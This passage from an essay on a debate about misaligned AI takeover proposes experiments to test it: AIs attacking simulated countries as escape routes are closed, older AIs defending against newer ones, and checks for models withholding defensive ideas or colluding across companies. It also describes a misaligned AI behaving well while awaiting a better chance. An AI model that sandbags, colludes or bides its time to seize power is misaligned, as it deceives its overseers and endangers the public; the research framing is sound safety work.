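### What would change people's minds

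Kokotajlo invited Buterin and Davidson to write their own versions of *AI 2027*, in which misaligned AIs fail to take over even after winning leaders' trust. He predicted that they would struggle with the details. For instance, they would have to say who builds the tools that resist a superhuman persuader. Nobody can build those tools until 2028, and by then the leading AI may be undermining anyone who tries. Writing such a story would test whether the optimistic view is coherent, but a plausible story wouldn't show that events are likely to go that way.

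Experiments could measure some of the disputed quantities. Researchers could give a capable AI a realistic simulated country to attack, then close the routes one by one and record how often it still succeeded. If its success rate stayed at 95% until the last route was closed, that would support the sceptics. If the rate fell to 60% after the first closure and 30% after the second, the sceptics would have to explain why a more capable AI would be different. Repeating the experiment with stronger attackers would show whether the benefit disappears as capability grows.

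A simulation contains only the routes its designers put in, apart from accidental ones, so it would tend to make closures look more effective than they are. Attacks on a real, isolated laboratory network would better test whether an AI finds unlisted routes, but they would be risky because it might find some.

Researchers could test whether a lag is tolerable by having an AI from six months earlier defend a system against the newest attacker. Davidson's view would gain support if the older AI usually stopped the attacks, and if power stations and factories continued to take years to build. Kokotajlo's would gain support if the older AI nearly always lost, or if robots began building factories in weeks.

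Developers could also partly test whether AIs would sabotage defensive work. They could ask a model for defences in fields where they secretly knew the best answer, and see whether it held back an idea it could have produced. They could also give models from different companies a chance to collude, and offer a reward to any that reported it. Repeated honesty would be evidence against Demski's worry about current models, but weaker evidence about a superintelligence that could recognise the test.

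If superintelligent AIs failed to write secure software, Buterin would conclude that they were less powerful than people had feared, but a sceptic could conclude that attack is easier than defence. Researchers could test these explanations by checking whether the same AIs were good at breaking into the software they had failed to secure.

If no attack occurred, that would be only weak evidence that closing some routes had worked. A misaligned AI would behave well whether it had no way to succeed or expected a better opportunity in a year.
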